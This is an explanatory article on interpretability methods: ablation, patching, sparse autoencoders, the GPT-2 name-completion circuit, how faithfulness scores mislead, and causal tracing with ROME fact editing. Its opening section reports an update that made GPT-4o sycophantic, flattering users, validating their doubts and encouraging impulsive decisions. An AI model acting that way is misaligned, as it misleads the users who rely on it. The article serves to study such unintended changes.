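# Splitting trained neural networks into components, and how far single summary scores can be trusted

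## What it means to split a network into parts and find what drives a change

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Developers then usually fine-tune the network, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. The resulting network, called a descendant, behaves differently from the original, called the base model. The difference is sometimes what the developers wanted, but it can also include a habit that nobody intended. Either way, someone may want to know which part of the network produced the change, so they can undo it or predict when it will show up again.

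GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT in early 2025, is a well-documented example. In late April, OpenAI released an update that made the model sycophantic, and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of the cause. The update combined several candidate improvements, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thought that together they might have tipped the model into sycophancy. The problem had not shown up in the scores OpenAI relied on. Its standard evaluations had mostly looked good, and so had a trial with a small number of users.

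That account names ingredients of training rather than a part of the network. Another OpenAI case shows how much the first kind of answer can explain. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models had a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* treats this as an example of reward signals (the scores that training uses to mark good answers) shaping behaviour in unexpected ways. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that the "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of those mentions. That is roughly 27 times its share, which a simple count of outputs can show without anyone looking inside the network.

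Many researchers still want to look inside the network. *What we learned trying to diff base and chat models* describes model diffing, the study of the internal changes that fine-tuning introduces, and suggests that model diffing might have caught the sycophantic update. Component analysis splits the network into parts and examines each separately. Whole-model analysis compares outputs, the total difference in weights, or some other global measurement without splitting the network.

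### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token's position. The numbers it computes while processing an input are its activations. Unlike the weights, activations change from one input to the next.

The computation runs through a stack of layers, each with an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. The attention module has several attention heads that run in parallel, and each head moves information from some positions in the text to others. The MLP then transforms the numbers at each position separately. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the routing of information to the heads and much of the retrieval of facts to the MLPs.

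Heads and MLPs add their results to the list of numbers at each position, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. For a network with L layers it ends up, leaving aside some rescaling, as

h_L = h₀ + Attn₁ + MLP₁ + Attn₂ + MLP₂ + … + Attn_L + MLP_L

where h₀ is the input converted into numbers and every other term is what one module added. This sum is a large part of why splitting a network seems feasible at all, but it is easy to read too much into it. Every module computes its term from the total so far, so a change to layer 3 also alters what layers 4, 5 and 6 add. The terms add up, while the effects of changing them need not.

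After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities for the next token. Researchers often measure a behaviour as the difference between two logits, such as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris" after the words "The Colosseum is in". In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer this measure to probabilities because a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

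### Ablation and patching

To find out what a component does, researchers interfere with it. Ablation removes its contribution, such as by setting its activations to zero or to their average over a dataset, and measures how the output changes. Patching replaces its activations with ones from a run on another input. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the activations, then run it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting the output of one MLP with the saved one. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that MLP handles something that differs between the two prompts. The experiment cannot detect components that work the same way for both, such as any that identify the sentence as English.

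Usage varies a little: *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats patching as one type of ablation. In both cases the effect of a component S is a subtraction,

effect of S = M(network as it is) − M(network with S replaced)

where M is the chosen measure of behaviour.

The same procedure works across two models. A researcher can copy a component's weights or activations from the descendant into the base model, or from the base model into the descendant. Searching for the components that matter most is called localisation, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes as a key step in explaining a network's internal mechanisms. A component is only a candidate driver of a behaviour change until an experiment of this kind shows that changing it produces a stated share of that change.

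### Three ways to choose the parts

The obvious parts of a network are the ones its designers built: layers, attention heads, MLPs, and the single neurons inside an MLP. They are easy to find and fixed in number, but a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a prominent explanation called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of the directions that stand for those features have to overlap. Ablating one neuron may then disturb many features at once.

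A second approach therefore looks for directions in the activations. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If x is the list of activations at some point in the model, then

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ, with most of the z's equal to zero.

The d's are the dictionary vectors. They are the same for every input, and there are usually several times as many of them as x has entries. Each z gives the strength of one direction on the input at hand, and the SAE computes it from x. In the standard version, training minimises

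‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

where x̂ is the rewritten version of x. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and λ sets the rate of exchange between them. The length of the d's also has to stay fixed. Otherwise the SAE could escape the penalty by shrinking every z and lengthening every d, with no gain in sparsity. An entry in the dictionary is a latent, though many papers say "feature". The approximation sign matters for the search for drivers, since whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct belongs to no latent, and an analysis of latents cannot assign a behaviour change to it.

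One can also split the weights themselves. Parameter decomposition, the most ambitious version, looks for a set of weight vectors that add up to the network's weights, each meant to implement one mechanism. Another version, which takes much less compute, ranks slices of the weights by how much fine-tuning changed them.

These choices can lead researchers to different parts of a network. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family with a related model specialised in mathematics, channel by channel (a channel is roughly one coordinate of the activations with the weights attached to it). It selected the 1 percent of channels whose activations differed most and the 1 percent whose weights differed most. The two sets overlapped by 3.8 to 5.6 percent, compared with about 1 percent for two random sets of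 that size. The two measures are therefore somewhat related, but they mostly pick out different channels.

### Two parts, four measurements

Suppose that fine-tuning changed just two parts, A and B, and that the score for some behaviour went from 0 to 6. Each part has an old and a new version, which gives four networks to test:

| | Old B | New B |
|---|---|---|
| **Old A** | 0 | 0 |
| **New A** | 2 | 6 |

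One researcher starts from the base model, which scores 0, and installs each new part on its own. Installing A raises the score to 2 and installing B leaves it at 0, so A gets credit for 2 and B for 0. Another researcher starts from the descendant, which scores 6, and reverts each part on its own. Reverting A lowers the score to 0 and reverting B lowers it to 2, so A gets credit for 6 and B for 4. The credits sum to 2 with the first method and 10 with the second, but the total change from base to descendant is 6.

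Both measured correctly. Their results differ because of the interaction, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the effects of changing each component alone, which here is 6 − (2 + 0) = 4. Those 4 points appear only when both new parts are in place, so installing one part at a time misses them. Reverting one part at a time counts them twice, because removing either part loses all 4 points.

Which pair of numbers to use depends on what one wants to know. The 2 is how much new A would have changed the score without B, and the 6 is how much the score would change if someone now took new A out. A researcher who measures one and reports the other can go wrong, for instance by concluding from the installation experiment that B is irrelevant and can safely stay. Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over every order of installation, sum to the right total (4 for A, 2 for B), but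 no swap of A in the table changes the score by 4.

Heimersheim and Nanda make a closely related point with logic gates. If a behaviour needs both A and B, repairing only one of them in a corrupted run doesn't restore the behaviour, but corrupting only one in a clean run breaks it. If A or B alone is enough, repairing either one restores the behaviour, and corrupting only one does no damage because the other still suffices. Some transformers have something like this second case, with backup heads that take over when researchers ablate the head that normally does the job. In a study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70 percent of the loss, so the ablation revealed only about 30 percent of the original head's contribution.

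Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), which compared open models from different companies, reports a lopsided result of this sort. When the researchers amplified one latent in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model's answers shifted towards assertions of American superiority, but suppressing the same latent had no notable effect. Perhaps it is seldom active on ordinary prompts, which would leave little to suppress. The latent would have seemed to control this behaviour if the researchers had only amplified it, and to do nothing if they had only suppressed it.

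Testing every combination of patched and unpatched components takes four measurements for two components and over a million for twenty. This is one reason exploratory studies typically patch components one at a time, even though doing so can miss interactions between them.

### When effects cancel

A total can also mislead when changes cancel out. Suppose a model scores 5 on some behaviour and fine-tuning changes two other parts, C and D. New C alone raises the score to 8, new D alone lowers it to 2, and both together leave it at 5. The two changes don't interact, and their effects of +3 and −3 add up to zero. Anyone who compares the two models on this score will conclude that fine-tuning did not affect the behaviour. If a later edit undoes the change in D, the score rises to 8, and the edit will look like the cause.

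Opposing components also occur in practice. Heimersheim and Nanda point to attention heads that consistently lower performance on a task, so that disrupting them improves it. Such heads make it hard to judge a circuit, a subset of components and connections thought to carry out a task. A researcher who finds half of the helpful components and leaves out all the harmful ones may seem to have recovered the model's full performance. One proposed remedy is to compare the whole distribution of outputs using KL divergence, which penalises deviations in either direction but also tracks variation irrelevant to the researcher's question. This remedy would fail for C and D if their effects cancelled in every output. Heimersheim and Nanda regard the problem as unsolved.

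### Three tests for a claimed driver

Anthropic's comparison could flag thousands of candidate latents at a time, and the company warned that only a small fraction of them might correspond to meaningful risks. Three tests help sort such candidates and the methods that produce them.

One test of a method is whether it predicts the result of an intervention. Many methods use a quick approximation to score the importance of components, without changing anything in the network. Barez and colleagues propose checking these scores by intervening on the same components and correlating the measured effects with the scores. Shi and colleagues likewise hold that the stronger claims about a feature require intervening and measuring the resulting change in behaviour. But Zhang and Nanda found that interventions could give disparate results depending on the metric and corruption method, and *Transformer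 Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that evaluations of circuits were sensitive to how the researcher ablates. A prediction is therefore much more trustworthy if it holds under several kinds of ablation than under only one.

The method should also beat a whole-model baseline, which can be simple. *Diff Mining* (2026) runs the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same texts, records how their logits differ for each token, and ranks the tokens by importance across all the texts. If the top of that list already reveals the purpose of the fine-tuning, a component analysis has to add something, such as the outcome of an edit that the list could not have predicted. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often claim gains in interpretability without adequately comparing their methods with behavioural methods or random activations.

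Finally, the method's score has to separate right answers from wrong ones. Most methods report a summary index, which combines many measurements into one number, and a high value means little until someone has computed the same index for an answer known to be wrong. Shi and colleagues cite SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values but that still scored close to fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations. Even the logit difference between the correct and incorrect answers can mislead. A corrupted run usually favours the incorrect answer, so a patch that damages the model indiscriminately lowers that answer's logit, and the difference rises as though the patch had restored the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately.

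## The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small

Researchers have tried these methods on the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, more than on any other language-model circuit. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Barez and colleagues count the work among the studies that extended circuit analysis from image models to language models. It explains a behaviour rather than a change in behaviour, but any search for what drives a change relies on the same ablations and the same kind of score. Other researchers have had years to check both on this circuit.

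### The task and the heads

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates and called the task indirect object identification. Across 100,000 prompts, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and it was the higher of the two 99.3 percent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 percent for the same model. The lower figure may come from a stricter count, since a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank a third word above both.

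The proposed mechanism finds the names, discards any that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. It uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes. Head 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each word to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", find the first one and pass on its position |
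| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Do the same by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly copy names, but matter little until the name movers are gone |

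The name movers copy names in general. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring output tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject, here "John") pass on two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for its position. Wang and colleagues patched in all six combinations of altered and unaltered signals and found that the results came close to

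logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name signal. The average error was 7 percent of the normal logit difference. The two effects nearly add up, so a researcher who studied one signal at a time would have got roughly the right answer.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output. Ordinary patching of a head also changes everything downstream of it, which makes it hard to tell whether the head acts on the output directly or through other heads. Their technique, path patching, isolates the direct route from a head h to a later receiver, such as the logits or the input of another head:

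1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again, with h set to its value from the altered prompt and every other head held at its original value. Record what the receiver would compute.
3. Run the original prompt once more, with only the receiver set to the recorded value, and measure the change in the logit difference.

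With the logits as the receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. Using the name movers as receivers then identified the S-inhibition heads, and using those as receivers identified the duplicate-token and induction heads. The previous-token heads were found last, as inputs to the induction heads.

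According to the finished account, the model works by discarding repeated names, so repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should confuse it. Wang and colleagues tested this on ordinary prompts by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model preferred the wrong name on 23.4 percent of prompts, up from 0.7 percent. When they added another mention of "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 percent. This supports their account of repetition. But they concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit, so the result doesn't show that a component analysis was necessary.

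### Backup heads

To check for heads they had missed, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. Path patching on the ablated model then revealed other heads that had taken over the name movers' function. The researchers selected eight of these as backup name movers, using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary.

Ablating one head at a time therefore underestimates the importance of both the name movers and their backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues measured this effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11 percent, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so nearly half of the joint damage came from an interaction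 that separate ablations could not have revealed.

Gong and colleagues also ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers by the effect of ablating each one in the intact model. A backup ranked above a non-backup with probability 0.60, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Their own method ablates each head once with the name movers in place and once without them, then ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. This raised the probability to 0.94. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the probability fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular and not to damage in general.

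However, the method has to start from a known set of main heads, which is often what a researcher is trying to find. It was also much weaker outside this circuit. Across 12 test cases covering four mechanisms, the rank correlation between its scores and the measured repair averaged 0.12.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one increased its contribution. For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer lowered the top answer's score by less than the layer's direct contribution to it. They had expected the drop to be at least as large as that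 contribution.

### Negative heads and the size of self-repair

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to the same names as the name movers but lower their logits. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedging might protect the model from large losses when it is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined head 10.7 across the whole training distribution and found that its main role is to suppress tokens that earlier layers predict and that have already appeared in the text. This improves the calibration of the model's predictions. The mechanism explained 76.9 percent of the head's impact. Deleting the head because it hurts name completion would probably make the model worse elsewhere.

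Negative heads also distort the results of ablating other heads. Ablating the name movers leaves less of the right name's signal to suppress, so the negative heads suppress it less. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, head 10.7 even began to promote the right name. *Copy Suppression* attributes 39 percent of the self-repair in a narrow task to this reduced suppression.

A third contribution comes from layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. If an ablation shrinks the stream, the rescaling enlarges whatever remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributed part of the effect to normalisation, but concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured the contributions separately in GPT-2 XL, a larger model from the same family. With ten heads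 ablated, repair totalled 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from backup responses in other heads and MLPs. The rest came from the release of copy suppression and the final normalisation. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed and found that the backups kept about 80 percent of their growth.

There is also a dispute about whether backups switch on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts respond to the main component all the time, following a straight line:

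E = own + γλ

Here E is the contribution of a downstream part to the right answer, and λ is the strength of the main component's signal. λ is 1 in normal operation, 0 when the signal carries no information about the answer, and −1 when the signal has the value for the opposite answer. "Own" and γ are constants for each part. If γ is negative, the part contributes more as the signal fades, with no need for a switch. On true-or-false questions in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 downstream parts, and negative for 52 of those. In the name-completion circuit, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test fit the line, all with negative slopes.

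The backup heads' contribution in Gong and colleagues' data fits a straight line fairly well, although they call these heads dormant. The backups already contributed 0.57 before any ablation, and their contribution grew step by step as more name movers were ablated. An experiment that compares only the intact model with the fully ablated one cannot distinguish linear growth from sudden activation. In both cases, ablation understates how much the name movers contribute.

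### One score for the circuit

Having proposed a circuit, a researcher can remove everything else and see whether the model still performs the task. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model, and F(C) the average when only the circuit C is left intact. The usual faithfulness score is

faithfulness = 100 × F(C) / F(M)

Wang and colleagues measured F(M) = 3.56 for the full model and a gap of 0.46 between model and circuit, so the circuit recovers 87 percent of the model's score. They replaced each head outside the circuit with its average activation over prompts containing three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name should come next but removes the information about which name. They left all the MLPs intact, so the score measures the 26 heads together with every MLP. When they ablated all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

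A cruder circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, scored better. Its gap was only 0.1, or about 3 percent of the full logit difference. This is the distortion Heimersheim and Nanda warned of, since the cruder circuit left out the heads that lower the score. A researcher choosing between the two circuits by faithfulness would have picked the one without the backup and negative heads, which were the study's most unexpected findings.

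Wang and colleagues therefore added a criterion called completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to react alike to further damage. For every set K of heads in the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. There are far too many sets to test them all. When Wang and colleagues chose K at random, or removed one class of heads at a time, the 26-head circuit did well and the cruder one did visibly worse. They then searched for the most damaging K, adding one head at a time, and found a discrepancy of 3.09 for the 26-head circuit. That is 87 percent of the logit difference they had set out to explain. The cruder circuit had similarly large failures under this search.

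Completeness scores can also mislead. Gong and colleagues tried two ways of choosing eight heads to add to an incomplete version of the circuit, and measured how closely each result matched the full model's response to removing the name movers. Choosing the heads with the largest effects after the removal gave the better score, a discrepancy of 0.18, while choosing those whose effects had grown most gave 0.24. Yet ablating the second set reproduced the effect of ablating the known backups much more closely, with a KL divergence of 0.17 compared with 0.46 for the first set.

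### How the ablation method moves the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders reran the faithfulness test with small changes. They listed six choices that any such test involves and found that no two of seven earlier studies made all six the same way.

One choice is whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node replaces a head's output for every later component, while ablating an edge replaces only what one component receives from it. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Ablating edges instead raised the score substantially, and when ablation was restricted to the token positions the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100 percent, meaning that the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Ablating at every token position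 consistently lowered the score.

The score also depended on the replacement value. Patching in activations from a single altered prompt, known as resampling, gave lower scores than using averages. The difference was statistically significant for nodes (p = 0.00001) but not for edges. Averaging over more prompts steadily raised the score.

Another of their examples shows why the replacement value matters. Pythia 2.8B, a language model, has to predict which of three sports an athlete plays. If researchers replace all of its activations with averages, it gets about 33 percent right, the same as guessing. If they use activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, it gets 0 percent, because the replacement supplies a wrong answer. A circuit that gets 40 percent right is therefore about 7 points above the first baseline and 40 points above the second.

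Zero ablation can push a component even further. Suppose its activation is 5 when the right answer is "true" and 3 when it is "false". Setting it to 4 would remove the information. But 0 is four times as far from that midpoint as the "false" value, so setting the activation to 0 acts as an exaggerated "false" rather than a deletion. Ahmad and colleagues show that averages and resampled values also fall at different points on this scale from one prompt to the next, and the experimenter doesn't choose the point in any of these methods.

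### Averages and single prompts

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts first and then took the percentage. Miller and colleagues found that taking a percentage for each prompt and averaging those gave substantially higher scores. Three invented prompts show how far apart the two can be:

| | Full model | Circuit alone | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt 1** | 6 | 3 | 50% |
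| **Prompt 2** | 3 | 1.5 | 50% |
| **Prompt 3** | 1 | 4.5 | 450% |
| **Average** | 3.33 | 3 | 90% or 183% |

The ratio of the averages is 90 percent, and the average of the ratios is 183 percent. The 90 percent figure looks good, even though the circuit produces only half of the full model's logit difference on two of the prompts and 450 percent of it on the third. If the full model's logit difference on the third prompt had been 0.01 instead of 1, that prompt would have scored 45,000 percent.

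Something like this seems to happen in the real circuit. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, probably from prompts where the full model had almost no preference. Scores varied widely among ordinary prompts too, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. They were also systematically higher when the sentence opened with the name it later repeated. The 87 percent figure reasonably describes average performance over these templates, but it gives little assurance that the circuit explains any particular completion. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case alongside the average.

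### Scores under a fixed protocol

Faithfulness scores arguably remain comparable as long as researchers state the whole protocol and keep to it. Some of Miller and colleagues' own evidence supports this. They studied tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit is known. One of these models, which computes the proportion of x's in a string so far, has a connection that carries only information about position. That information is the same for every input, so resampling the connection changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the computation. The connection is therefore part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. Earlier researchers had judged three automatic search methods, all based on resampling, against the zero-ablation circuit, and the methods appeared to make mistakes. All three were perfect when judged against the resampling circuit.

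The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark applies the same idea by testing many methods within a common framework. *MIB* (2025), the paper that introduced it, found that the best methods for locating circuits were attribution methods, which estimate the importance of each component, and methods that optimise a mask over the network to select the circuit. The benchmark also tests how well methods locate particular concepts in a model's activations. On that test, the latents of sparse autoencoders did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activations.

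*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Entrants submitted either circuits of several sizes or an importance score for each component, and the organisers scored them by the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. This prevents entrants from reporting only the size at which their circuit looks best, but the area is still a single summary score and can hide a circuit's failure at one size. Combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well, which suggests that part of the disagreement between methods is noise that researchers can reduce.

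Researchers can use a shared protocol to find which method performs best under it, but they still have to justify the protocol. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) face the same problem with explanations that rate the importance of parts of the input, rather than with circuits. They show that three established measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and argue that an explanation's purpose has to guide the choice of measure. For the name-completion circuit, Miller and colleagues give the example that zero ablation is appropriate if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation if it should cover only the choice between names.

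Faithfulness scores for a base model and its fine-tuned version can be hard to compare even when the protocol is fully stated. Fine-tuning can shift a head's average activation, so a protocol that replaces each head with its average may insert different values in the two models. A difference between their scores could then come from the replacements rather than from the circuit. Inserting the same fixed values in both models would be a useful check, although values typical of one model may be unusual for the other.

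## Locating facts and skills before changing them

Many people who look for circuits like the one for name completion want to change the model, for instance to correct an outdated fact, remove dangerous knowledge or teach a skill without damaging others. A common method, called locate-then-edit or locate-then-update, is to find the components responsible for a behaviour and change only those. This method assumes that the best place to change a fact or skill is where the model stores it. Most tests of this assumption have found evidence against it.

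### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of patching that compares three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
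2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" at the input, so that the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and let the model continue from there.

The effect of the restored state is the probability it recovers:

indirect effect = P("Seattle" with noise and one state restored) − P("Seattle" with noise)

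Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model is about to output its answer there. When Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLPs and attention modules separately, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points at the end of the subject's name, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name.

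### Rewriting a fact with ROME

If that is right, we should be able to change a fact by editing one of those MLPs. Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to do this. ROME treats an MLP's second weight matrix, W, as a lookup table. The input is a key k that identifies the subject, and the output v = Wk encodes information about that subject.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes the subject's key, k\*, by averaging the MLP's activations for "Space Needle" after various random beginnings. It then searches for an output v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for disturbing the model's general description of the subject. Finally it replaces W with

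Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, because the denominator cancels. Many other matrices would also do this, but including C, which summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, selects the one that least changes what the table returns for those keys. The added term is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, so it has rank one.

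Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the purpose. After the edit, GPT-2 XL assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the original on essentially all the edited prompts and on 96.4 percent of paraphrases. On questions about similar subjects, the right answer was still more probable than the new one 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer worked just as well on the edited prompts, but it lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4 percent.

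ROME edits one layer, which Meng and colleagues chose using averaged tracing results. They also tried edits at many combinations of layer and token. The edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, roughly where the average tracing effect was largest, and the researchers took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there. But they also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If so, tracing a particular fact to a particular middle layer would hardly help in deciding where to edit it.

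### The same data, fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked the link for individual facts. They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. ROME edits layer 6 of this model by default, and a related method edits several nearby layers, but many of the facts had their largest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

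For each fact, Hase and colleagues measured the tracing effect at a layer (restoring five adjacent layers at a time) and then edited the fact at that layer. They scored the edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

where P is the probability of the new, false answer. A probability that rises from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.5, because the edit covered half of the distance to certainty.

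If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, the facts with large tracing effects at layer 6 should have the highest rewrite scores there. The correlation was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Three invented facts show how averages could have suggested otherwise:

| | Tracing effect, layer 6 | Tracing effect, layer 20 | Rewrite score, layer 6 | Rewrite score, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
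| **Fact 1** | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| **Fact 2** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| **Fact 3** | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| **Average** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

Layer 6 is a good layer to edit, whatever the fact. On average, it has both the larger tracing effect and the better edits, which makes tracing seem to identify the right layer. But fact 3 is much easier to edit at layer 6 even though its tracing effect is larger at layer 20. Within layer 6, the fact with the weakest tracing effect has the best edit.

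Hase and colleagues predicted the rewrite score from the layer, the tracing effect, or both. R², the share of the score's variation that a prediction accounts for, was 0.947 for the layer, 0.016 for the tracing effect and 0.948 for both. Adding the tracing effect to the layer therefore barely improved the prediction.

The 0.947 is itself a summary index, and it overstates how much the choice of layer matters. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 percent at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, layer 28. Nearly all the variation that the layer accounts for must therefore come from failures at layer 28, and the choice among the other layers makes little difference. Scores this close to the maximum also leave little variation for tracing to predict. Tracing's weak predictive power doesn't depend on this ceiling, though. For the score on paraphrased prompts, the layer explained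 only 28 percent of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised that to just 30 percent. Looking only at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers didn't help either. Hase and colleagues got similar results with a second dataset, with GPT-2 XL, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero.

### Four other kinds of edit

Replacing a fact may be the wrong test, since knowing where a fact is stored might matter more for other edits, such as erasing it. Hase and colleagues tried four variants of the task, each with four editing methods: ROME, a relative of ROME that spreads the edit over five layers, and fine-tuning of one layer or five. One of their prompts was "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The last column shows how much the tracing effect added to R² once the layer was known.

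| Task | What the edit tries to do | Added R² |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original task) | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.001 to 0.002 |
| Tracing Reversal | Make it give the answer from the corrupted run | 0 to 0.015 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0 to 0.003 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 0 to 0.011 |
| Fact Forcing | Make it answer "Spain" when noise hides the subject | 0.003 to 0.032 |

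Tracing results were related to editing success only in Fact Forcing, and mainly with fine-tuning. Fact Forcing uses the same noisy input as tracing, which also makes it the least useful variant in practice. Even there, the layer alone gave an R² of 0.634 for the method with the largest gain. Adding the tracing results raised this by 0.032, which would rarely change anyone's choice of where to edit.

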